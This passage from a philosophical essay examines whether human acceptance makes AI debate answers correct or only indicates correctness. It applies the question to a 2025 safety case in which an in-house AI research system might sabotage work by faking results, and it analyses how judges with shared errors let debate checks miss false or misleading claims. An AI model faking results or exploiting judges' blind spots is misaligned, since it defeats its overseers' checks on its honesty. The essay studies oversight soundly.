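However, Price's argument doesn't settle whether acceptance makes an answer correct or only indicates that it is. The argument requires a standard beyond anyone's present justification. If all judges would eventually settle on the same answer, that answer would be such a standard, because Alice and Bob could both be wrong about it now. The argument counts against defining correctness as acceptance only when judges would permanently settle on different answers, as they may if they start from different beliefs. Each answer would then be correct for the judge who accepts it, so the disagreement would disappear without anyone having resolved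 it.

Price does not think that "true" describes a match between statements and reality either. According to *Truth's dialectical role* (2024), he thinks that people use the word to express approval or disapproval of what others assert. The paper argues instead that people use it to acknowledge or reject a speaker's authority. If the paper is right, a developer who calls a system's answers true is treating the system as a source other people can rely on, as well as reporting that it won its debates.

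### Truth and human judgement in the 2025 safety case

The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues shows where a developer would need a notion of truth that is independent of the judge. In the sketch, an AI system does AI research inside a company, in a data centre with no outside connections. The system might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. The developer tries to show that the system is honest enough to use, and the sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers.

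This standard is stricter than everyday honesty, since an honest person can be mistaken. It also depends on what "correct" means. If the system repeats an error that every judge shares and no argument would remove, it counts as honest if acceptance makes an answer correct, but not if acceptance only indicates that it is correct, which is the reading Buhl and colleagues use.

The argument uses human judgement in M, the hypothetical computation in which simulated human judges settle the final dispute on every line of debate. Buhl and colleagues therefore need one claim that the judgements of the people being simulated have limited systematic error "with respect to reality", and another that the simulated judges have limited systematic error with respect to those people.

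Suppose that people are wrong about at most 3 per cent of the final disputes, and that the simulated judges differ from them on at most 2 per cent. The simulated judges are then wrong about at most 5 per cent. If "correct" meant "what these people would accept", the people's error rate would be zero by definition, and the simulated judges' maximum error rate would fall to 2 per cent. The system would look safer but would report just as many faked results.

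Evidence about human error is easiest to get in fields such as mathematics, where developers can compare people's judgements with known answers. But Buhl and colleagues warn that good results there may not carry over to other fields. Where answers can't be verified, they suggest checking whether people's judgements look roughly reasonable and show known biases. They admit that these checks could miss undiscovered biases, and that nobody knows how low the error has to be. They expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the argument.

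In fields where nobody can verify the answers, they still make the same claim about error with respect to reality, only with weaker evidence. They do not conclude that human judgement settles what is correct there. They also limit the sketch to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, partly because they expect people to have fewer systematic biases there.

Their plan for checking finished research shows why shared errors are a problem. A version of the system that wrote a paper debates several times whether the paper contains untrue claims, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every debate. If each debate missed a false claim one time in ten, for unrelated reasons, three debates would all miss it one time in a thousand. But if the judges miss the claim because they all believe it, three debates are no better than one. Buhl and colleagues add that these debates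 might also pass a paper whose claims are all true but subtly misleading.

### When a measurement contradicts the verdict

The three readings lead to different decisions when a verdict conflicts with a measurement. In an invented example from the kind of work the safety case covers, a program stores results it may need again in a cache and must delete some when the cache is full. Two AI systems debate whether the program would run faster with rule A or rule B for choosing what to delete. The judge picks A, and training rewards the debater that argued for it. A month later, an engineer runs the program a hundred times with each rule. It takes 63 seconds on average with A and 51 with B.

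A sensible developer would first check the measurement. The computer may have been busy with something else during the runs with rule A, or the test data may have been unusual. Suppose the developer rules out these explanations and the difference remains.

On the test reading, B was the right answer all along and the verdict was wrong. The developer should correct the reward and find out what misled the judge, which might have been an argument with a hidden flaw or a lack of data about how people use the program. The developer should also ask how many other verdicts have the same fault.

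Under the acceptance definition, the correct answer is the one the judge would accept after unlimited argument, so the developer should show the judge the timings and let the debate continue. If the judge switches to B, the first verdict was a bad guess about where the argument would lead, and the developer should correct the reward. As long as unlimited argument includes new measurements, the developer does much the same thing in this case under the acceptance definition as under the test reading.

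The two readings lead to different actions if the judge doesn't switch. Suppose the debater for A can always find another reason to distrust the timings, and the judge would accept these reasons however long the debate went on. A developer who holds the acceptance definition should keep rewarding A, while one who treats acceptance as a test should stop using this judge for questions about speed. A defender of the acceptance definition could reply that no reasonable judge would go on ignoring the timings. That is surely right, but the obvious reason to call the judge unreasonable is that the program runs faster with B.

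If the verdict is treated as a stand-in, the developer only has to ask whether it is still a good training target. It isn't, because the developer wants fast programs and can easily time them. The developer should reward speed directly and save debate for questions that are harder to measure, and needn't decide whether the verdict was false.

This is good engineering, but suppose the next debate is about which rule will make the program easier to maintain over ten years, which nobody can measure this month. A developer has reason to trust the judge less now on this question only if they think the judge could be wrong about maintenance. Thinking so means accepting the test reading, on which acceptance indicates that an answer is correct but doesn't make it correct.

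The choice of reading also affects how a developer counts errors. Suppose the judge has given 10,000 verdicts about the speed of programs. The developer measures 200 of them, picked at random, and 14 conflict with the measurements. On the test reading, about 7 per cent of all the verdicts, or roughly 700, are probably wrong. On the acceptance definition, the developer would have to show the judge all 14 measurements and count only the verdicts that the judge would eventually change. If the judge would never change three of them, the estimate would fall to 550, although the speeds of those three programs would be the same as before.
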